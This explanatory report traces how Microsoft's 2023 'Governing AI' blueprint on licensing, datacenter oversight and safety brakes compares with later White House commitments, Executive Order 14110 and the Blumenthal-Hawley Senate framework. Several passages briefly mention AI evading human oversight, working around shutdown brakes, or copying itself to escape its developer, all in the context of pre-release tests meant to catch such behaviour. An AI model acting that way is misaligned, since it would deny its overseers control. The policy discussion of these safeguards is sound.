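# How Microsoft's 2023 "Governing AI" blueprint influenced US AI policy, 2023–2024

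## What did Microsoft propose in May 2023, and which of its ideas were already in circulation?

Microsoft published the policy report *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* on May 25, 2023. In it, the company asked governments to license the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models and the datacenters that run them, to require emergency controls on AI in critical infrastructure, and to make AI and cloud companies verify their customers' identities. At the time, the United States had no law written for the most advanced models. Between July 2023 and January 2024, the White House, two senators and the Commerce Department put forward measures that resembled parts of the blueprint. The resemblance does not prove that Microsoft influenced them, because several of the ideas were older than the blueprint and some had come from the government.

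Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, wrote the foreword and presented the proposals the same day in Washington. According to CyberScoop's *Microsoft urges lawmakers to adopt new guidelines for responsible AI*, the audience included members of Congress, government officials, labor leaders and civil society groups. Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, asked Smith how lawmakers could slow down and regulate AI without losing ground to China.

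Microsoft had a stake in nearly everything it proposed to regulate. It had invested in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and supplied the computing power OpenAI used to train its models. When the two companies extended their partnership in January 2023, OpenAI (2023) confirmed Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, as the exclusive cloud provider for all its work, and Microsoft (2023) announced that it would build OpenAI's models into its own consumer and business products. The Washington Examiner's *Microsoft president lays out proposal for regulation of artificial intelligence* (2023) put the recent investment at more than $10 billion. Microsoft also sold other companies access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, through its Azure OpenAI Service. OpenAI had developed GPT-4 in a datacenter complex west of Des Moines, Iowa, on a supercomputer that Microsoft built only for OpenAI.

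In *Governing AI*, the podcast recording of the launch speech, Smith expected listeners to notice this. He told them, "We fit in at every layer," and added that it would be a mistake to think the plan was only about big companies.

### The five points

The blueprint has five parts:

1. Build on existing government safety frameworks, above all the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards.
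2. Require "safety brakes" on AI systems that control critical infrastructure.
3. Create a legal framework that follows the structure of the technology, with licenses for the most advanced models and for their datacenters.
4. Promote transparency, and give academics and nonprofits access to AI.
5. Form partnerships between governments and companies to use AI against problems that new technology brings.

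The material on partnerships mostly states Microsoft's intentions. On transparency, Microsoft promised an annual report on its own handling of AI and supported a public register of high-risk systems and a national computing resource for academic researchers. The first three parts contain the proposals most relevant to US law.

### Three layers, three sets of duties

Microsoft's central idea was that legal duties should follow the way companies build and deliver AI. A person uses an application, such as ChatGPT or the Bing search engine. The application passes the person's request to a model, such as GPT-4, which runs on specialized chips in a datacenter. Different companies may control the application, the model and the datacenter, so Microsoft proposed separate duties for each of the three layers.

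Microsoft wanted few new laws for AI applications. It reasoned that a bank barred from racial discrimination in mortgage lending is still barred when it uses software, and that no court will accept the defense that "a machine made me do it". Microsoft thought regulators lacked expertise. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, would need staff who could judge a drug company's use of AI in clinical trials. Microsoft acknowledged that Google had recommended something similar a week earlier.

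For models, Microsoft thought existing law was not enough. Its concern was a small class that it named "highly capable" models, those at or near the frontier of what AI could do. Developers could not fully predict what these models would be able to do, and had sometimes learned the limits only after releasing them to users. Microsoft credited American developers with high safety standards but argued that society should not depend on their self-restraint. It therefore supported a new regulator that would license the development and deployment of highly capable models. A license holder would have to:

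- notify the regulator before starting a large training run;
- assess the model's risks, looking in particular for dangerous or unexpected new capabilities;
- have experts inside and outside the company test the model extensively before release, with several checkpoints along the way;
- limit deployment according to the risk that remained, and monitor the model after release.

Microsoft did not make clear when a company would need the license. The blueprint covers licenses "to develop or deploy" a model, which suggests that a company might need permission before training. In the launch speech, Smith described a license that a company obtains before deployment, after informing the agency of its tests, and he wanted the process to be fast enough not to slow innovation. The timing matters to developers because a regulator that can refuse permission to train has much more power than one that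 receives notice of training and rules on the finished product.

Any such law also has to define which models it covers, and Microsoft considered two kinds of threshold. The first is based on compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Regulators can measure compute, and it roughly tracks capability, but a fixed threshold goes out of date as more efficient training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. The second is based on capability itself, using a list of abilities that matter to safety or security, or that are new enough to need study before developers go further. Microsoft judged a capability threshold more durable but much harder to write, since researchers had not yet agreed on what to measure. It recommended starting with a compute threshold and replacing it with a capability threshold "in short order".

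The blueprint went furthest at the datacenter layer. Microsoft argued that model licensing would be hard to enforce without control over the places where developers train and run models. Highly capable models need large clusters of scarce chips, which few sites have. Datacenter operators would need their own licenses, which would require them to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security, safety design and possibly export control compliance. Once licensed, they would have continuing duties, such as protecting models from theft and sharing information about threats with the developer and the regulator.

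Microsoft borrowed part of this from banking. Under "know your customer" (KYC) rules, banks verify the identity of their customers, build a picture of the risk each one poses and watch transactions for suspicious activity. Microsoft extended the principle to AI under the name KY3C:

- **Know your cloud.** The developer of a powerful model must know where it trains and runs the model, and must use a licensed datacenter.
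- **Know your customer.** The company that deals directly with a customer must know who that customer is. Depending on the case, this could be the model's developer, the seller of an application or the cloud operator.
- **Know your content.** The public should be able to tell, from a label or other mark, when AI has produced a video or audio file.

Microsoft proposed requiring cloud operators to know their customers only "in certain instances", such as sensitive uses, and left open who should collect and keep the data about them. The basic idea already existed in cloud policy, since an executive order of January 2021 had called for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies.

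In a single sentence, Microsoft also suggested, as "one possible approach", that any use of compute large enough to be consistent with a large training run be reported to a regulator. The regulator could then investigate, for instance by checking whether the developer had a license. A developer would find it much harder to hide a training run from the company renting it the chips than from the government. Microsoft gave no figure for "large" and did not say who would file the report, though the passage is about datacenter operators.

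Critics of Microsoft and OpenAI suspected a commercial motive. They told CyberScoop and others that licensing could hurt start-ups, and recalled that Meta had also called for regulation once it was in trouble with Congress. The datacenter proposal gives the suspicion some support, since a rule that confines the most advanced models to licensed sites favors companies that already own such sites. Microsoft replied that developers could choose from several vendors or license their own facilities. Both options would exist in principle, but few companies could afford a facility like the one in Iowa, which has more than 10,000 advanced graphics processors.

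### Safety brakes

The proposal on critical infrastructure concerned AI that runs things like electricity grids, water systems and city traffic. Smith compared the safety brake to the one that Elisha Otis demonstrated in New York in 1854, when the inventor cut the cable of an elevator with the crowd watching and the car did not fall. Microsoft set out four steps for governments:

1. Define the class of high-risk systems. Microsoft suggested systems that affect large networks, handle physical inputs or outputs, operate with some autonomy and could cause large-scale harm. An office productivity tool at a power company would not count.
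2. Require developers to build safety brakes into these systems by design.
3. Make sure that operators test and monitor the systems, each in the setting where it will actually work, so that humans stay in control.
4. Allow such systems to run only in licensed datacenters.

The last step links the brakes to the licensing regime. If the power company's own controls failed, the datacenter operator could slow or stop the system with a separate set.

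Microsoft itself raised the objection that a system more capable than its operators might work around the brake. In response, it cited tests by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, which had examined GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and concluded that neither could evade human oversight or make itself hard to shut down. Microsoft did not claim that these results applied beyond the models of early 2023, and it called for more research and an industry-wide commitment to such tests.

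The core of Microsoft's definition of a brake was government language more than three years old. Microsoft wrote that a system should have "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences" and be able to "disengage or deactivate" if it shows unintended behavior. The Defense Department's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, from February 2020, uses both phrases under the principle that military AI must be "governable". Microsoft's wording follows this final text rather than an earlier draft, the Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, which has "unintended harm or disruption" instead of "unintended consequences". Microsoft named no source in that passage, but coincidence is unlikely. The elevator comparison and the extension to civilian infrastructure may have been Microsoft's contribution.

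### The NIST framework and the White House meeting

The government's role is even clearer in the procurement proposal. NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after Congress directed it to develop one in a 2020 law. The framework is voluntary guidance for organizations on how to govern, map, measure and manage AI risks. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes an open, 18-month development process with more than 240 organizations. Microsoft was one of them, so it had some part in developing the framework it praised.

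On May 4, 2023, three weeks before Microsoft published its blueprint, Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials met the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. According to the White House (2023) readout, officials urged the companies to act consistently with the NIST framework and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the administration had published the year before. The meeting also covered transparency, AI testing and security against attack.

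Microsoft made several of the blueprint's promises explicitly in response to that meeting. It committed to applying the NIST framework to all its AI services. It also promised that experts independent of the product team would "red team" any high-risk system before deployment, meaning that they would deliberately attack it to find its weaknesses. In another commitment to the White House, it promised an annual transparency report. Microsoft made these commitments two months before it joined other companies in making pledges at the White House in July. At this stage, then, at least some of the influence ran from the government to the company.

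Microsoft added a proposal to give the voluntary framework some force through an executive order. Companies selling "critical decision systems" to the federal government would have to attest that they followed the framework. These are AI systems that can meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to essential services. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies buy and spend, would tell agencies to buy such systems only from vendors who had made the attestation. A new program office at NIST would set the minimum standard. Federal agencies might also have to apply the framework to AI they developed themselves.

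Vendors would certify their own compliance, and the proposal included no outside audit. Microsoft took the mechanism from federal cybersecurity policy, under which suppliers already made similar statements. It was attractive because a president can change procurement rules quickly, without waiting for Congress. It would also have suited Microsoft, which had just committed to meeting the standard.

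### Altman's call for licensing

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended AI licensing in testimony before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on May 16, 2023, nine days before Microsoft released its blueprint. The subcommittee's chair was Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and its senior Republican was Josh Hawley of Missouri. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific rules, according to the U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*. Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licenses, a set of safety tests that models must pass before release, and independent audits. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control.

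Like Altman, Senator Lindsey Graham supported a federal agency for AI. He compared AI with nuclear power, where nobody may build a plant without a license, and wanted the agency to be able to revoke licenses. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a frequent critic of the industry, proposed a safety review like the one for new drugs and an agency that could recall products. The law firm Pillsbury listed Graham and Senators Dick Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporters of a federal agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed and argued for rules on particular uses of AI, which existing regulators could enforce, though she conceded under questioning from Graham that some tools might need a license.

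Microsoft endorsed Altman's call by name, but their positions differed. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was meant for much more powerful future systems, not for what models could do at the time. Microsoft used GPT-4 as its example of a highly capable model, which implies that licensing could begin with models already on the market. Altman also left datacenters out of the three rules he gave Kennedy, while Microsoft thought datacenter operators were essential to enforcement.

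Altman spoke about licensing before Microsoft did, but this doesn't establish that the idea came from outside Microsoft. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, and the blueprint refers to "forthcoming contributions" from colleagues at OpenAI on the same subjects, so the two companies knew something of each other's plans. Support from Graham and Marcus is better evidence that the idea had independent backing. Altman later changed emphasis. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, where Smith was on the same panel, he urged the country to keep doing what had worked, testimony that Fortune (2025) described as "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance.

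### How to tell influence from similarity

Many people proposed similar things within a few weeks, so the blueprint may not have influenced a later measure that resembles it. Influence is more likely when three conditions are all met.

To show borrowing, the wording or the particular design should match. "License AI" is too general to count, but a duty on datacenter operators to report large training runs is specific enough to trace. Microsoft's wording closely matches the Pentagon's definition, though in that case Microsoft borrowed from the Pentagon.

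There should also be documented contact between Microsoft and the people who wrote the measure, such as a meeting, testimony or a public acknowledgment. Such contact is weak evidence on its own, because both Microsoft and its competitors had access to the White House and Congress throughout.

Finally, no earlier source should explain the measure equally well, which is the hardest condition to meet. A federal agency that adopts the NIST framework needs no prompting from Microsoft, and a senator who wants a licensing agency could have got the idea from Graham or Altman. Microsoft may still have influenced a measure that fails this test, because a large company's support can help advance an idea that others had first. Comparing texts cannot show that kind of influence, so one would need evidence from the people who drafted or negotiated the measure.

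## What did the White House take up in its 2023 commitments and executive order?

President Biden's administration adopted weaker versions of Microsoft's proposals on reporting and content labelling, and launched a research computing pilot that Microsoft had supported. It did not adopt licensing or mandatory safety brakes, and it limited customer checks to foreign users of American cloud services. The evidence comes from the voluntary commitments of July 2023 and from Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023.

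### The common commitments and Microsoft's own list

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments on AI at the White House. All seven accepted the same text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), in which they promised to:

1. have people inside and outside the company red-team their models;
2. share information about risks with governments and other companies;
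3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine a model's outputs, from theft and leaks;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. help users recognize AI-generated audio and images;
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
7. carry out research on risks to society, such as discrimination;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

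The text does not call for licenses, checks on customers' identities or safety brakes. The provision closest to a brake calls for red teams to test a model's capacity to control physical systems, but not for a way to shut the system down. Of the three parts of KY3C, only "know your content" has an equivalent, in the fifth commitment. Officials wrote in the introduction that AI would require "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement", so they wanted binding rules of some kind, but they did not say that these should include licenses.

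The commitments that concerned particular models applied only to those more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. Microsoft had used GPT-4 as an example of a model that might need a license. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best model. Under the old wording, a company behind the leaders would have committed to little. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

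Microsoft went further than the common text in a separate list of 14 pledges dated July 19 (Microsoft, 2023). It pledged to support a licensing regime for highly capable models (pledge 8) and KYC for AI services (pledge 9). The details under pledge 8 repeat the main features of the blueprint's plan, including a new regulator, licenses for datacenters and the possible reporting of large uses of compute. The common text has none of this. Either the administration did not want it or some of the other six companies would not accept it, and the published documents don't show which.

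Both pledges committed Microsoft to support a policy, but not to carry it out. Pledge 9, for example, did not require the company to verify any customer's identity. The details of pledge 5 included a more concrete promise on safety brakes. If Microsoft was building a system that used a highly capable model to control critical infrastructure, it would include brakes that kept the system under human control. The promise would not cover a controller that a power company built for itself on Microsoft's cloud, whereas the blueprint had proposed a law for all such systems.

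Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI also limited the list. Microsoft promised outside red-teaming for highly capable models it might later train in-house. For the OpenAI models it was already selling, it would refer customers to OpenAI's test results.

The July 19 and July 21 versions of the list both support licensing. In an update for the British government's AI Safety Summit that autumn, Microsoft cited the July 21 version for a sentence about the flow of information between license holders and their regulator. The July 19 version has almost the same sentence. The update also endorsed a "globally coordinated licensing regime", so the company had not dropped the idea after the White House left it out. Microsoft had given licensing less prominence in July, however. The text of Brad Smith's announcement, *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI*, highlights the research computing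 pilot, a public register of high-risk systems, the NIST framework and cybersecurity, but mentions neither licensing nor KYC.

Smith described the common commitments as "crafted by the Biden-Harris administration". Similarly, in May, Microsoft had made several promises in response to a White House meeting. But the companies helped shape the commitments, since Smith also wrote of the industry coming together to "hammer out" the steps.

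### Executive Order 14110, provision by provision

The White House announced on the day of the commitments that it was developing an executive order, according to an archived copy of its *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. Microsoft's list already included suggestions on federal procurement for such an order. A year later, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) described the order as having "built on the voluntary commitments". This links the order to the shared commitments, but not to the ideas that only Microsoft had put forward, which have to be compared with the order itself.

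| Provision of the order | What Microsoft wanted | How close they are |
|---|---|---|
| Developers report on very large training runs | Licenses, with advance notice of large training runs | Weaker form |
| Owners of large computing clusters report them | Licenses for datacenters | Weaker form |
| Agencies assess AI risks to critical infrastructure | Compulsory safety brakes | Different measure |
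| Commerce studies content labelling | A legal duty to label | Weaker form of a widely shared idea |
| Pilot of a national research computing resource | The same pilot | As requested, but older than the blueprint |
| Risk rules for agencies that use or buy AI | Vendors attest to following the NIST framework | Same aim, different mechanism |

**Training reports.** The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), directs the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that develop "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, by automating cyberattacks or by evading human control. Developers had to report:

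- current and planned training, and how they protected it from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they were securing them;
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to reduce the dangers.

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23.

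The order gave the government much of the information that Microsoft wanted license holders to provide, but no power to stop a developer, so a company could report alarming test results and still release its model. The order also combined a definition based on capability with a compute threshold that officials could revise, much as Microsoft had recommended. But Microsoft had suggested no figure, and Altman had also called for a threshold, so the resemblance is too loose to show that the White House borrowed the idea from Microsoft.

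The executive order required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. This covered clusters in one datacenter with fast internal connections and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach the 10^26-operation threshold in just under 12 days, but real training takes longer because chips rarely run at their theoretical maximum.

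This provision is more likely to reflect Microsoft's influence, because datacenters were in Microsoft's plan but not among Altman's recommendations to the Senate. But Biden imposed none of the security standards that Microsoft wanted licenses to require. The idea may also have come from inside the government, since the Commerce Department already controlled exports of advanced chips and had its own reasons to want to know where they were.

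Biden ordered the agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, in sectors such as energy and water, to assess within 90 days, and then every year, how AI could make those systems more vulnerable. The Department of Homeland Security had to work the NIST framework into safety guidelines for infrastructure owners. Officials would then take steps to make suitable parts mandatory. The department also had to set up an advisory board on AI safety and security. Its first members, in April 2024, included Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

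The core of Microsoft's proposal was a requirement to build in a way to shut an AI system down, and the executive order did not include one. The order relied on agencies that already oversaw each sector and on a 2001 definition of critical infrastructure. It also used the NIST framework, but this is no sign of Microsoft's influence because the framework was the government's own.

**Content labelling.** Microsoft thought labelling AI-generated content would require new laws. Biden's executive order instead called for a sequence of studies and guidance. Commerce had 240 days to report on methods such as watermarking, then 180 days to write guidance. The Office of Management and Budget then had another 180 days to tell agencies how to label their own material. If each step took all the time allowed, the last would be due in June 2025, after Biden left office. The order did not require private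 companies to label anything. All seven companies that made the July commitments had already promised to work on the problem, so the provision can be explained without Microsoft's proposal.

**Research computing.** The order gave the National Science Foundation 90 days to launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which would give academic researchers access to computing power, data and models. Microsoft had promised in July to explore taking part in such a pilot and was already in talks with the foundation. This is the closest match in the order, but the plan was not Microsoft's own. Biden asked the foundation to follow the recommendations of a federal task force, which had published its final report in January 2023. Microsoft became one of the pilot's private contributors when it opened in January 2024.

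**Federal procurement.** Microsoft's July list repeated the blueprint's proposal on vendor attestation and added that the government could write standard contract language and train its purchasing staff. Biden used the Office of Management and Budget, as Microsoft had suggested, but for a different purpose. The office had to set minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety, such as monitoring a system after deployment and letting people appeal to a human. It drew these practices partly from the NIST framework and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

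Instead of the vendor attestation Microsoft wanted, the order called for recommendations on the "independent evaluation of vendors' claims", a stricter approach than letting vendors vouch for themselves. It also left out the NIST program office Microsoft wanted. Some of the procurement work also carried out a 2022 law on federal AI contracts, which already required agencies to publish lists of their AI uses. Biden expanded these lists, which somewhat resemble Microsoft's proposed register of high-risk systems but cover only the government.

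### Why the order required reports but not licenses

A president can direct federal agencies to use powers that Congress has already given them. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act to require the reports from developers and cluster owners. This 1950 law lets the government collect information from companies about industries important to national defense. He therefore justified the reports as a way to verify the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for defense. He relied on emergency powers for dealing with cyberattacks for the provisions on foreign cloud customers.

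A licensing regime requires a law that prohibits people from training or releasing certain models without permission, gives an agency the power to grant or refuse that permission, and sets penalties for violations. No existing statute did this for AI models, so the White House could not have created Microsoft's proposed regime by executive order, even if it had fully agreed with the company. Michael Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote more generally in a July commentary, CNAS (2023), that the administration had relied mostly on nonbinding statements and voluntary frameworks, and that going further would require Congress.

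### The reporting rule and the revocation

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make the reports quarterly. Developers would report if they had carried out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within the next six months. Owners of large computing clusters would also report quarterly. The rule would have turned a presidential instruction into a standing regulation, but it still would not have let the department approve or block a model.

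Commerce had not finalized the rule when Donald Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025. Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 that day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The proposed rule then had no order behind it, and the new administration did not finalize it. The Defense Production Act remained in force, so the obstacle was political rather than legal.

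The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that agencies had completed more than a hundred actions on schedule in the executive order's first year. This was the administration's own account, and many of the actions were reports or guidance that a later administration could ignore.

More of the rules for the government's own AI survived. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget replaced Biden's guidance but kept chief AI officers in agencies and minimum safeguards for "high-impact" uses, including testing before deployment and continued monitoring. Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* describes a July 2025 order by Trump that allows agencies to buy only language models that prioritize accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality. Neither the new guidance nor the order adopted Microsoft's idea of vendor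 attestation.

Trump later returned to oversight of the most advanced models, again without licensing. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify by testing their ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. Microsoft had favored a similar threshold, based on capability rather than compute. But the scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

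### Did the companies keep their commitments?

Critics doubted from the start that the July 2023 commitments would have much force. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2023) noted that some of them called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The commitments set no deadlines for most of the work and no penalty for failing to do it.

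The most detailed check on the commitments, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), scored all 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed, using a set of criteria for each of the eight commitments. The average score was about 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Microsoft was among the top six, which all scored at least 60%. These six were also the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group on AI safety. Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher.

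Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, including Meta, Nvidia and Apple. These scores may understate the companies' security, because a company can have good security and choose not to disclose it. But the public can't distinguish a company that keeps its security secret from one that has neglected it, which is critics' main complaint about voluntary pledges. A licensing regime would have let a regulator inspect the security in confidence.

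Microsoft kept at least one promise that went beyond the common text. It published its first annual transparency report in May 2024 and said in the report that this fulfilled its pledge of July 2023. Publishing a report is much easier to verify than supporting a licensing law.

Companies replied that the commitments had been useful even without enforcement. Amazon's vice president of public policy, Shannon Kellogg, called them a foundation for work with policymakers in the United States and abroad, according to Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. Others told Transformer that voluntary measures were faster and more flexible than legislation, and let lawmakers see how a policy worked before adopting it. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, did not think society could rely on voluntary testing indefinitely.

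The argument about flexibility has some support, since Biden turned the voluntary sharing of test results into compulsory reporting within months. It is a weaker argument for going no further, because the companies had said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues, and Congress passed no law that did so.

### The 2026 Accord

The White House turned to voluntary promises again on September 29, 2026, with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, internal and external audits, and board oversight, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The emphasis on auditing addresses one of the main criticisms of the 2023 commitments. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that the Accord was a single page with no penalties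 or timeline.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord, although Nadella attended the White House lunch where the other companies agreed to it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had circulated the draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had helped gather support. Stan quotes Zuckerberg calling the Accord "a start" rather than "the only thing that we will ever do".

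## Why did the Senate licensing plan that Microsoft backed not become law?

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley released an outline for an AI law that included a licensing regime, which the White House could not have created by executive order. Microsoft endorsed the outline within days, but the senators apparently never turned it into a bill. In 2025 they introduced a narrower bill that would require developers to submit to government testing but not to obtain licenses. By then OpenAI had turned against prior approval, and the White House was warning that regulation would hold the industry back.

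### What the framework contained

The outline that Senator Blumenthal's office published, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, has five parts:

- **Licensing.** Companies would register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. A license would depend on programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and reporting of harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants.
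- **Liability.** People harmed by AI could sue the companies responsible. Congress would clarify that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not apply to AI.
- **National security.** Export controls and sanctions would limit the transfer of advanced models and hardware to China, Russia and other adversaries.
- **Transparency.** Developers would disclose information about training data, accuracy and safety, and give independent researchers access to data. Providers would watermark deepfakes or otherwise identify them.
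- **Consumer protection.** People would control how AI systems used their personal data, and companies would face strict limits on generative AI involving children. Companies using AI in high-risk situations would have to install "safety brakes".

Blumenthal and Hawley's examples of "safety brakes" were telling people when AI is making decisions about them and letting them ask for a human review. Microsoft had used the phrase to mean a way to shut an AI system down. The senators' measures would help someone whose loan application an AI system had rejected, but they would not stop a faulty grid controller. The senators may have taken the phrase from Microsoft, but their proposal was different. Notice and human review were already principles in the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

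The licensing terms match Microsoft's more closely. Both plans proposed a new regulator and testing before release, and both used GPT-4 as an example of a model that might need a license. But the senators also wanted to license high-risk uses, whereas Microsoft had preferred to leave most applications to existing law. The senators' plan left out licenses for datacenters and advance notice of large training runs, and did not specify the grounds for refusing a license.

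Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency, safety tests and audits in his May testimony, which explains this part of the framework at least as well as the blueprint does. At a hearing on September 12, 2023, Blumenthal said he could "tie the proposals to specific comments made by Sam Altman" and other earlier witnesses, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025). Smith had not testified at the subcommittee's two earlier AI hearings.

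However, Blumenthal opened the September hearing by saying that he had been encouraged by his conversations with industry leaders "like Mr. Smith" of Microsoft. He did not say whether he had talked with Smith before he and Hawley wrote the framework, or whether Smith had suggested anything in it.

### What Smith told the Senate

Smith called the framework "a very strong and positive step". When Blumenthal asked whether a licensing regime and an oversight body would be enough, Smith replied that licensing was "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" but could not address every problem. He repeated the blueprint's point that existing agencies would need expertise in AI. He also compared the license to a driver's license, which a person must have before driving.

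Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked whether the license would permit training a model, selling it or using it. Smith answered that it should "mostly" be a license to deploy. He said a developer might also have to tell the regulator when a training run began and ended, much as an aviation regulator follows the construction of a new airliner. Ossoff then asked who would need the license if Microsoft put one of OpenAI's GPT models into its Office software. Smith thought it should generally be the company offering the model, just as Boeing must have a new plane certified before an airline can fly it.

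These answers clarified much of what the blueprint had left vague. The regulator could stop a company from releasing a model, but in most cases not from training one.

At the hearing, Smith urged the senators, "Let's require licenses for advanced AI models", but his written statement was more cautious. *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (Smith, 2023) supported the framework's general approach but said it was "appropriate for Congress to consider" a licensing law. It also said Congress should think carefully about the effect on open-source models. The blueprint had listed duties for license holders, but the statement said only that a licensing regime "may require" them.

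Smith's written statement was firmer on datacenters than his spoken testimony, repeating the main points of the blueprint's licensing plan. When he spoke to the senators, he asked for security requirements at datacenters but mentioned licensing them only in an example about exports. He also credited the framework with recognizing the need for safety brakes, then described Microsoft's own four-step version, which was not in the framework.

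### The objections at the hearing

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, warned against "half measures", by which he meant steps that are necessary but leave companies' financial incentives intact. His examples included audits, assessments and certifications, which he thought companies could reduce to box-checking. The framework's licenses would have relied on similar procedures. Hartzog preferred rules on how companies design AI, legal duties of loyalty and care toward the people it affects, and bans on practices such as emotion recognition and predictive policing. He thought lawmakers who went straight to guardrails skipped the question of whether some systems should exist.

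Smith agreed with Hartzog that half measures were not good enough, but he wanted a licensing system that would approve safe products, while Hartzog wanted some products to be illegal however well they performed in tests. Hartzog did not reject the framework, though, and praised the senators for combining several kinds of rules.

William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, doubted that the United States could control the development of AI. He argued that no country or company held a "chokepoint", because researchers had published the algorithms and foreign firms could supply chips. He added that even a very large model would fit on a big USB drive, and that developers who could not build their models in America would build them elsewhere. But he thought governments could effectively regulate how people used and deployed AI, and he accepted licensing for services in high-risk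 sectors.

The copying Dally described is a serious problem for any licensing regime, because a regulator can inspect the datacenter where a developer trains a model but not every computer to which someone later copies it. His claim about chips was less convincing. Training the most advanced models took thousands of specialized processors, and the Biden administration had already restricted sales of some of them to China in October 2022. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to play down the usefulness of such controls.

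Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had a more practical objection. He did not think the Senate was "nearly ready" to write a bill that looked "like somebody designed it on purpose", and he expected "baby steps". His bill with Senator Brian Schatz would have given consumers only the right to know that content came from AI and who owned the system.

The exchange with Ossoff supports Kennedy's view. Ossoff repeatedly asked the witnesses to define which models the law should cover, since Congress would have to write the definition. Smith called it one of the critical questions that people in industry, government and academia were still trying to answer. Dally wanted the answer to depend on how a model is used, with stricter rules for a medical system than for one that controls a building's temperature.

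Hawley supported licensing but would not accept it as Microsoft's answer to present problems. He pressed Smith to raise the minimum age for the company's Bing chatbot from 13 to 18, which Microsoft could have done that day without a new law, but Smith would not commit to it. When Hawley asked why parents should trust Microsoft, Smith said that he was not asking for trust and that this was "why you have a licensing obligation". Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed.

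### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

Licensing can favor big companies even if the regulator treats everyone equally. A company with its own lawyers, safety testers and datacenters can afford to apply, while a start-up may not. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies were stoking fears of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source AI. Dally also worried about "huge barriers" for academics and entrepreneurs.

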